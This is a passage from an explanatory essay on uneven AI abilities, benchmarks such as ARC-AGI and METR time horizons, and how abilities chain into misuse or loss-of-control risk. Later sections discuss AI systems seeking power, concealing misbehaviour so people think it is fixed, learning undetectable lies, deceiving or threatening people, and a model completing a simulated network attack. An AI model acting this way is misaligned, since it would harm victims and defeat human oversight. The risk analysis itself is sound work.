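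The choice of tasks matters too. One option is to take them from cognitive psychology, which sorts human abilities into ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to read at a glance. These categories may miss skills that an AI has but people don't. Another option is to use lists of job skills, though one European list has about 14,000 of them. A third is to look at what people use AI for, but this gives results only once the AI is in use.

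*J*'s most serious limitation for judging danger is that it does not show which of a model's abilities are strong. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores were swapped, its index would still be 1.50. A model that was excellent at virology and poor at poetry could have the same index as one with the opposite abilities, and only the full profile would distinguish them.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

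METR compares tasks by how long they take people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is how long the task takes a person, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tasks give an average *s* of about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

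The original tasks all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks from several fields and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Kind of work | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
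| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | None given |

Video has no meaningful horizon because longer videos were hardly any harder for models. In computer use, many failures came from a very basic step, clicking in the right place. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that the developers of the OSWorld benchmark examined. Toner describes a Gemini model that tried to sell merchandise online in 2025 and wrote a blog post complaining that the shop's publish button didn't respond, when it had been clicking in the wrong place. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, typically taking under two minutes per task, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%.

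METR warns that each of these estimates is noisy. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR had to assume that *s* was 0.6, and many of the human times are estimates. Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to run and score, and reinforcement learning improves models most on such tasks. The comparison leaves out most of the skills needed by managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States. The data are also old. METR's later figures cover only software and related tasks, and on its time horizons page, updated in May 2026, METR still refers readers to the 2025 comparison for other kinds of work.

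Even within software, a model's success can vary a good deal between tasks of similar length, which its horizon does not show. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest, so the horizon does not mean that it had a roughly even chance on every task of about that length.

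### How abilities can correlate and still be uneven

Several statistical studies seem to contradict this. David Ilić, Ryan Burnell and colleagues, and Yangjun Ruan and colleagues each analyzed the benchmark scores of many language models and found that one or a few underlying factors account for most of the differences between models. More recent work by the research group Epoch AI supports this finding. A model that does better than its rivals on one benchmark usually does better on others too, much as the general factor would predict for people.

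The ARC-AGI results show the same thing on a small scale. ARC Prize's published results table has scores on all three tests in the series for 19 of the models listed between July and November 2026. The correlation between these models' scores on the first two tests works out to 0.97. A high correlation is unsurprising because both tests use the same kind of puzzle.

The two findings don't conflict, because correlation studies compare models with one another, while jaggedness describes how a model compares with people. Here are three invented models tested on three tasks, where human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on each.

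| | Mathematics | Programming | Counting objects | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 20 | 1.31 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 40 | 1.31 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 60 | 1.31 |
| Human average | 50 | 50 | 80 | |

Each model scores 20 points more than the previous one on every task, so the correlation between any two columns is 1, and a single number per model would fully describe the differences between the models. Yet model C is two standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and one below it in counting. All three models are equally jagged, because going from A to C raises every z-score by the same amount.

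Someone who knew only that C was the best of the three at mathematics could correctly predict that it was also the best at counting, but not whether it counted as well as a person, because a correlation doesn't show where the human average lies.

Real correlations are also imperfect, so a model can depart from the pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. But on ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Some of that gap may come from the software around the models, because the ARC-AGI-3 scores appear to be each model's best result with any set-up.

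### How long a weakness lasts

ARC Prize builds its tests from puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, so the scores are a good record of how quickly such weaknesses disappear. ARC-AGI-1 was released in 2019, and for about five years larger models with more training data made little progress on it. Scores rose after developers trained models to reason step by step before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, and the winning score in its yearly competition rose from 24.03% in the first year to 91.25% in the second.

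ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve every game, but the best AI score in March was 0.50%. Two models released that spring scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize figures cited in ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

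OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the second jump to better reasoning, and that Opus 5 had translated some of the puzzles into algebra. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it turning the games into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So Astra may have got around its trouble with pictures by turning them into symbols, which it handles very well. That method works in a game with fixed rules but might not help much in a crowded street.

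Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with a different software set-up. OpenAI had drawn attention to the effect of the set-up in July, when its researchers could not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics but was failing at two-dimensional puzzle games. The official set-up deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so it lost what it had worked out so far.

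OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarised older material instead of cutting it off when the context window filled up. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under official conditions. Its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize later added a second official set-up that keeps the model's reasoning in much the same way. This table combines The Decoder's figures with later ones from Faisal.

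| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI produced the 38.3% figure itself, so it is less certain than the others. Keeping the reasoning raised each model's score by 30 to 48 points, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard set-up. So the models improved a great deal, but the low scores in July also reflected poor elicitation. By December, the best result with the standard set-up was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

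The set-up also changed how much longer reasoning helped. OpenAI's models have a setting for how long they reason before acting. With the standard set-up, raising it from medium to maximum took GPT-6 Astra from 38.6% to 62.7%. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting in that range, so a tester who tried only longer reasoning would have missed the larger gain.

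François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, rules out helping a model with software that was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, presumably because the score would then partly reflect the programmer's work. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

METR tries to improve elicitation without tailoring the software to the test. Its researchers adjust the tools and prompts on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set and check whether it cheated or ran out of computing budget. Even so, while a high score that survives checks for cheating shows that at least one set-up works, a low score shows only that the model failed with the set-up the testers chose. This matters if the ability is dangerous, because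 the developer's customers may find a better set-up after release.

The quick rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores does not show that models now learn everything new as easily as people do. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that closed games with fixed rules leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. ARC Prize plans a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Scores will presumably start low, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models cannot do. The series is therefore good evidence that a known weakness can disappear within months, but poor evidence of how many weaknesses remain.

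### Whether profiles will even out

Some people expect jaggedness to be temporary. Toner, who disagrees, describes their common argument that once AI systems can do AI research, they will be able to improve themselves at whatever they are still bad at. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses this way. METR's comparison gives some support to the idea that jaggedness is temporary, since progress had not levelled off in any of the fields METR examined.

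Suppose, based on METR's figures, that the horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than the one for software, and that both double every four months. Fifty is between five and six doublings, so if the trends continue, computer use will reach each level nearly two years after software does, and its horizon will remain 50 times shorter. Driving would fall further behind, because its horizon takes 20 months to double, and in that time a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

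Toner argues that AI abilities will stay uneven because the causes of the unevenness will persist. Better training doesn't make a business strategy quicker to check or remove the enemy from a battlefield. She accepts that AI may eventually do better than people at most or all things, and compares the time before then to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The fluid will eventually reach an even temperature, but until then the hot and cold swirls matter to anyone inside. She therefore thinks people should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

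The two sides may partly mean different things by "even". Morris and colleagues' index caps z-scores at 3, so a model that beat people by more than three standard deviations at every task would have an index of zero, even if its lead were far larger at some tasks than at others. A profile can therefore become even by the index while the differences between the model's abilities keep growing.

ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models overcome weaknesses fastest when a computer can score every attempt and the task can run entirely in software. Weaknesses at physical work have lasted longer, though the production-line result suggests that models may overcome these too, one setting at a time. Coey adds that in May 2026 every model still made basic mistakes at some tasks, while the best performance kept rising. He concludes that judging AI by its worst performance is closer to incautious than cautious,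 because a very uneven model will be far ahead of people at most other tasks by the time it matches them at its weakest.

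## How abilities combine into the capacity to do harm

The type of harm determines whether a model's best or worst ability matters more. A burglar has to get into the house, find the jewellery, leave unseen and sell what he took, so failing at any step ruins the plan. But he can get in by picking a lock or climbing through a window, so he needs only one of those two skills.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines two kinds of model. In a *conjunctive* model, a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can't be more probable than the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. The strongest route therefore matters most when any route will do, while the weakest step, called the *bottleneck*, limits a plan that needs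 every step.

Most plans mix the two, with several possible routes and several steps along each. If every step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of success is

P = 1 − ∏ over routes (1 − ∏ over steps *p*),

where *p* is the chance of success at one step and ∏ means "multiply together". The inner product gives the chance that one route works from start to finish. The outer product gives the chance that every route fails.

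*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks as a combination of alternative routes and required steps. An attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the software. If these methods work 40% and 30% of the time (invented figures), independently of each other, an attacker who tries both gets in 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. The attacker then has to move through the network and get the data out, and each further step lowers the overall chance of success.

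### A chain with one weak step

Suppose a harm takes ten steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 5% of the time at the tenth. It completes all ten 0.99⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 4.6% of the time. This table shows how that rate changes as the model's abilities change, again assuming the steps are independent.

| Each of nine steps | Tenth step | Average of the ten | Whole chain | At least one success in 20 tries |
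|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 90% | 4.6% | 61% |
| 100% | 5% | 91% | 5.0% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 99% | 50% | 94% | 46% | over 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 82% | over 99% |

Suppose a harmful task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them but only 5% of the time on the tenth. Its chance of completing the task is about 4.6%. Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise that only to 5%, while raising the weak step to 90% would raise it to 82%. A test of one strong step would give 99% whether the weak step was at 5% or 90%. A single impressive result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can complete the whole task, even when the task requires the ability tested.

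The average is also a poor guide. The model that scores 80% at everything has a lower average than the one with a single weak step, but it completes the chain more than twice as often. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which measures models in ten areas of cognition, compares an artificial mind to an engine that runs only as well as its weakest parts. It nevertheless combines the areas by averaging, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets strengths make up for a severe weakness. It proposes the *generalized mean* instead:

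*M* = [(*x*₁^*q* + … + *x*ₙ^*q*) / *n*]^(1/*q*), with *n* scores in total.

Setting *q* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values of *q* give more weight to low scores. For the first row of the table, the mean is 90% when *q* is 1 and 34% when *q* is −1. A mean that gives more weight to low scores may suit a definition of general intelligence, but it measures danger less well because a particular harm may not require the weak ability.

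Economists have a similar problem when they predict which jobs AI will change. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on the *O-ring theory* of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. It finds that the share of a job's steps that AI can do may be misleading when the steps depend on one another, and that the order of the steps also matters. For example, if the only step that needs a person comes last, the AI hands over its work once, but if that step comes in the middle, the person also has to hand the work back.

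Repetition can make up for unreliability. An attacker with a 4.6% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries, if failures have no consequences. But failures usually do have consequences, such as using up materials or alerting the victim. If each failure carries a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught, his chance of success within twenty tries falls to about 31%. If it carries a 50% chance, his chance of success falls to about 9%. Repetition is therefore most useful for harms that people can attempt anonymously and with few resources.

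### Why steps are not independent

Multiplying the average success rates of an attack's steps can greatly understate the danger, because some targets are easier than others at every step. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all companies have poor security. Each step works 90% of the time against those companies and 10% of the time against the rest. Each step then works 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the five averages gives about 3%. But the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time against the companies with poor security and almost never against the rest, so the true success rate is about 30%.

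The same dependence can make repetition much less useful. Suppose the model's 5% success rate on its weak step means that the step always works against one target in twenty and never against the rest. Twenty tries at a single target then have about a 5% chance of producing a success, instead of 61%, though one try at each of twenty different targets still has a 61% chance. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks partly fit this pattern.

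One solution is to define each *p* as the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have worked. Anterola and colleagues do this, which makes multiplying along a route exact. But such a *p* is hard to measure. A *component test*, which tests a single skill, usually gives the model a fresh start that it wouldn't have in a real attack. An *end-to-end test*, in which the system has to complete a whole realistic task, includes the effects of earlier steps.

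The two methods can give very different results. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the estimated chances of success at the stages of a ransomware attack and got 8.4% overall. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six out of ten runs. The test sets the attacker's way in beforehand, but leaving that stage out of the calculation only raises the result to about 14%. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates describe ransomware and the simulated attack was a network takeover. Anterola and colleagues treat the gap as an unsolved problem in their model.

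An AI model could make an attack more likely to succeed by improving a step that already succeeds every time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of an attacker studying a victim beforehand. In some of the paper's risk models, this step can't fail, but how well the attacker does it changes the odds of success in every later step.

Difficulties can also make one another worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with one added difficulty, such as a planted instruction or a faulty tool, and on tasks with several. About 19% of the failures in the combined tasks didn't appear in any of the matching runs with a single difficulty, though some of these may be chance, since a model's results vary between runs. So dependence between steps doesn't always make a system more capable than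 tests of its components suggest.

Research on long tasks illustrates how hard it is to choose between these explanations. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord treated a task as a chain of independent subtasks that must all succeed. If a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. A model that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. (A minute here means a minute of the time a person would need.)

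Ord gave up this hypothesis in 2026, after later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ).

Here *s* sets the time scale. When κ is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and when κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites κ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.75, a system that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 31% of two-hour tasks. With a κ of 0.37, it would succeed at 41% of them.

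One explanation for the falling risk of failure is that a model that has got through the start of a task is more likely to get through the rest. Another is that some tasks are easy for the model and others hard, so it fails early at the hard ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that distinguishing these explanations takes repeated runs on the same task rather than a single run on each. The distinction affects estimates of danger because, under the second explanation, a model might complete one kind of attack nearly every time and another kind never.

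People have ways of recovering when a plan goes badly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) mentions learning during the task and sudden insight, and gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm, and then works much harder. By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, stuck with a bad strategy in a chess endgame. A later model may not make this mistake, but the ability to notice that a plan is failing would help at every step of a chain.

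### Who supplies a missing ability

The simplest way to fill a gap in a model's abilities is to have a person do the step the model is weak at. If that person succeeds 90% of the time, the two together complete the ten steps 82% of the time, even though the model has not improved. The bottleneck therefore depends on the user as well as the model. For a biologist it might be programming, and for a programmer it might be laboratory work.

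A tool can also make up for a missing ability. Claude Fable 5 solved far more of the visual puzzles described earlier when it could write its own image-processing code. *A Definition of AGI* calls it a *capability contortion* when a system uses its strengths to get around a serious weakness, and warns that such contortions create a brittle illusion of general ability. This is a good reason not to conclude that the system has the missing ability. But a brittle workaround may be enough to do harm, because an attacker can often choose a situation in which it works.

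A group of different models can fill more gaps in ability than copies of one model, since one model may be good at a step that another can't do. Copies all have the same weaknesses, so if one can never do a step, a thousand probably can't either. But if one copy succeeds 5% of the time, and its failures are largely due to chance, at least one of a thousand copies will probably succeed. Copies can also divide up work that would take one of them too long.

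The number of attempts matters for the total damage. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm per year as

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that each succeeds and *h* is the damage from a success. In their illustrative model, AI adds 20% more attempts to steal passwords, of which 12% succeed, and 10% more ransomware attacks on large companies, of which 60% succeed. The password thefts do more additional damage, $19.2 billion a year compared with $12 billion, because there are so many of them. The researchers chose most of these inputs themselves, so the dollar figures aren't forecasts. They also point out that automated attacks could be far more numerous than the model assumes, since the number of human criminals would no longer limit the number of attempts.

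### Carlsmith's three conditions

One strong ability may be enough for misuse, but loss of control requires a system to have more abilities of its own, because nobody is deliberately helping it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes three properties that would make an AI system a concern for loss of control.

The first is *advanced capability*. The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is *agentic planning*. The system makes and carries out plans to achieve an objective, using a model of the world. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet this condition unless it chooses its words to advance an objective. The third is *strategic awareness*. The system understands what it could do with more power,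 about as well as a person would. It could work out, for example, what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board.

A system must meet all three conditions, but it can meet the first in many ways. Carlsmith requires the system to outperform people at "some set of tasks", but says it need not do so in every area that matters strategically. It can also consist of many smaller systems working together. A jagged system could therefore meet all three conditions, as long as its weaknesses don't include planning or understanding its own situation.

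Even then it might not succeed in taking power. Carlsmith says it would probably need money, computing power and ways to hide what it is doing, among other things. Beating the best individual hacker is also easier than beating a large organisation with good defences and AI systems of its own. But a system that can't do physical work could get people to do it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Carlsmith thinks his conditions are closer to necessary than sufficient for danger, and doubts that any threshold of ability is both.

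The conditions describe what a system can do, and Carlsmith treats what it would try to do as a separate question. His argument for catastrophe has six premises, and he gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Multiplied together, these gave a risk of about 5% by 2070, an estimate he raised to over 10% in 2022. Since people will build many such systems, something may have many chances to go wrong. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* raises an estimate of 5.25% to about 25% partly for this reason, while accepting that the systems' outcomes are highly correlated. Five or six independent chances would produce the same increase, so the correlation makes many systems add much less risk than they would if their outcomes were independent.

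The harm a system can do also depends on its access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says researchers don't yet understand well how a system's abilities contribute to loss of control. It concentrates instead on outside factors, such as what people use the system for and the environment it runs in. A model that can already send payments and run programs on a company's servers needs fewer abilities to do harm than one that has to break into those servers first.

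### Lists of necessary abilities

To judge whether a system could do some harm, people often start by listing the abilities a person would need, but the list may describe only one route to that harm. A person who wants to get into a locked account might need to know the owner well enough to guess the password, but a program can try millions of passwords. Similarly, Deep Blue used fast search in place of human judgement about chess.

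An extra route can only raise the chance of success. Suppose the human route has the ten steps in the earlier example, which the model completes 4.6% of the time, and another route has three steps, each of which the model completes 80% of the time. The second route works 51% of the time, and at least one of the two works 53% of the time. A tester who knew only about the first route would report 4.6%. So a system's failure on a list of human abilities shows at most that it can't succeed by one route.

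Lists can also leave out steps that people take without thinking. Nobody planning a burglary writes down "notice if the plan is going wrong", because any competent adult would do that anyway. If a model lacks such an ability, as Claude Code did in its chess endgame, a list drawn from human experience makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

How much ability is dangerous also depends on the world around the system. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term *crucial capability* for an ability that could make a system dangerous at a high enough level. For example, how much skill with biological weapons would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences against them are. Sotala adds that whoever has authority over a country's nuclear weapons could start a world war without superhuman intelligence. His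 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* concludes that crucial capabilities could appear at any point between narrow AI and systems far more intelligent than people.

### Narrow or general danger

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that, if progress remains jagged, the first large-scale harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Its main example is an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon. Such a person needs only a model that is very good at biology.

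Morris and colleagues put more emphasis on a model's *floor*, the level it reaches across all areas. They think catastrophic acts such as planning a biological attack usually require reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, not one narrow skill. A rising floor may therefore be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans, and they expect it to make new dangerous strengths more likely. A very jagged system might still need people to fill its gaps. Those people would also supervise it, so the researchers suggest it would arguably be less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities.

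Part of this disagreement comes from considering different harms. Transformer focuses mainly on misuse and accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything people can. It doesn't need to accept this, since Carlsmith's conditions allow for a system with serious weaknesses.

The two sides disagree about misuse. A biological attack does take many skills, as Morris and colleagues say, but the model doesn't need all of them, because the attacker may already have some. Transformer's expert, however, must already be able to do almost everything else and must also want to kill people, and few people fit that description. A model that can do more of the steps would be useful to many more people, including novices, and trials in biology try to measure how much models help novices. Narrow ability is therefore enough for some misuse,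 but more people could attempt it as the floor of a model's abilities rises.

For loss of control, the floor matters more. But an AI system's dependence on people protects us only if those people know what they are helping with. A technician who receives an order and a payment may not know that an AI system sent them. Gaps in ability can also cause accidents. Morris and colleagues describe a system with superhuman skill in a narrow area but without the common sense to foresee the effects of its actions. They also accept that people who watched only the floor could be surprised when a model suddenly became very good at something. They offer no data on how jaggedness relates to actual harm, and call for research on the question.

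### More warning or less

Uneven abilities could give people more time to prepare. A model might become good at one dangerous step while still failing at the others, so researchers could study that skill before anyone could use it to do much harm. People who believe that AI has a strong general factor, meaning that its abilities tend to rise together, have less reason to expect this warning. If all abilities rose together, the dangerous ones would arrive at about the same time.

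Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give some warning of loss of control. They may lie or try to get into computers they aren't allowed to use, and do it badly enough for people to catch them. He calls such incidents *warning shots* and thinks early ones are more useful, because the systems are easier to stop and researchers have longer to respond.

But when a system lacks one necessary ability, its other abilities can keep improving without much effect on what it can complete. Once it gains the missing ability, all of them become usable. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate on the weak step from 5% to 90% moves the average score from 90% to 98%, which could look like routine progress, but it raises the chance of completing the chain from 4.6% to 82%.

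Something similar happened on the simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished in ten runs. Mythos Preview, released in April, averaged 22 steps and finished six times. In an earlier evaluation it finished only three times out of ten, so its exact success rate is uncertain. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps but finished only twice, so the average is a poor guide to the chance of completing the whole attack.

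A model's success at a whole task can also change suddenly when its abilities are even. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of ten steps completes the chain 11% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time at each step completes it 60% of the time. A tester could detect this improvement by measuring any of the steps. If one step is weak and the model succeeds 99% of the time at each of the others, its chance of completing the chain is about 0.91 times its chance of completing the weak step. Measuring that step would give an excellent warning, but testers may not know which step it is, especially if they based the list of steps on how a person would do the task.

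The gap can also close within months, as it largely did on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Such games are easier to practise than many real tasks, but if a missing skill improved that fast, models could go from succeeding rarely to succeeding often between two annual reviews.

For loss of control, the missing ability might be concealment. Carlsmith points out that a system which understands why power would be useful may soon also understand how to avoid getting caught. It might then misbehave openly for only a short time, and when it stopped, people might think they had fixed the problem. Training that punishes a model for lying could have the same result if it taught the model to tell only lies that nobody would detect.

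Clear warnings may not be enough either. Developers might see the danger and carry on because they fear losing to a competitor. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

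## What happened when the markers were passed

AI systems have passed many of the milestones named as signs of danger or of approaching general AI, and no catastrophe has followed. Jaggedness is an obvious explanation, because most of these systems lacked other abilities that a person who passed the same milestone would have. Some systems may also have passed only an easy version of the milestone, or had no chance to do damage. In some cases, too little time has gone by to tell.

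### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of warning signs in MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The four canaries were machines that frame their own learning problems, self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with Amazon's Alexa. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's replies.

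To show how far off the last marker was, Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. He found it hard to believe that AI was about to take over the world when it couldn't work out that "it" meant the trophy.

Etzioni had adapted this sentence from the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles described earlier. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts what happened to them. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the puzzles in 2010 as a better test than Turing's. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as "large" and "small" in the trophy sentence, and this difference changes what the pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so guessing scores 50%. People usually score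 between 90% and 96%.

In a 2016 contest, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar puzzles. Language models reached 72.5% on the standard set in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, three months before Etzioni's article came out. He had tested a consumer product that was far behind research systems.

The test's developers had relied on the bundling assumption. They believed a system that knew enough to solve the puzzles would know a great deal more and could learn the rest. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the paper and now accept that solving the puzzles doesn't show common sense. About 14% of the standard sentences could be solved from word associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Models that chose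 the right answer often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

Douglas Hofstadter, who had once expected so much of chess programs, predicted this outcome in an email to Davis in February 2011, warning that engineers would find clever tricks for the puzzles without getting any closer to understanding language. A year later another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the test's creators whether passing it would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Anyone who proposes a marker could usefully answer the same question beforehand.

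Later models use pronouns correctly in ordinary conversation, so AI has passed this marker much more thoroughly than it had in 2019. Common sense has improved less evenly, and GPT-6 Astra still misses much of what people notice in everyday photographs and videos.

The other three canaries are in a more mixed state. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in several American cities. Its cars keep to areas the company has prepared, whereas a licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar city. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses why driving took so long. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at board games within hours by playing against itself. Cars also improve by collecting data and retraining, but each round requires driving on real roads, and safety limits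 how quickly a company can expand that, so the process took more than two decades.

Etzioni said that an AI doctor would have to do much more than read scans, including interviewing patients, thinking about complications and consulting colleagues. Google researchers tested the interviewing part with AMIE, a chatbot that questioned actors playing patients. In results published in 2025, specialists rated it above primary care doctors on most measures. But the doctors also had to work by text, which most of them don't normally do, and nobody's health depended on the outcome. Models still have surprising gaps in medicine, such as Astra's trouble with microscope images.

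Etzioni used "framing a learning problem" to mean something like what a teenager does when she wants independence from her parents, decides to learn to drive, notices that she is bad at parallel parking and practises it. The critic on LessWrong agreed in 2020 that AI probably wouldn't do this within ten years. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana released an "AI Scientist" that came up with its own hypotheses about a computer program, tested them and wrote up the results. But people chose the program for it to study, and experts found the papers trivial and badly reasoned.

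### Five minutes of conversation

Etzioni did not count the full Turing test as a canary because he thought passing it would be a sign that human-level AI had already arrived.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of its games when instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% when instructed only to convince the interrogator. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%.

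Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 met that standard even with the plain instructions, with interrogators right in 64% of those games. But a tester who tried only those instructions would have concluded that people could usually spot the machine.

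The interrogators rarely tested the witnesses' intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict, and not knowing something could make a witness seem more human. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, which suggests that experts with more time would have caught GPT-4.5 more often.

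The result shows that a model can pass as a person for a few minutes, which is useful to fraudsters, but not that human-level AI has arrived. GPT-4.5 passed the test before any system could drive everywhere a person can or do all of a doctor's job, so the abilities arrived in a different order from the one Etzioni expected.

### Olympiad mathematics

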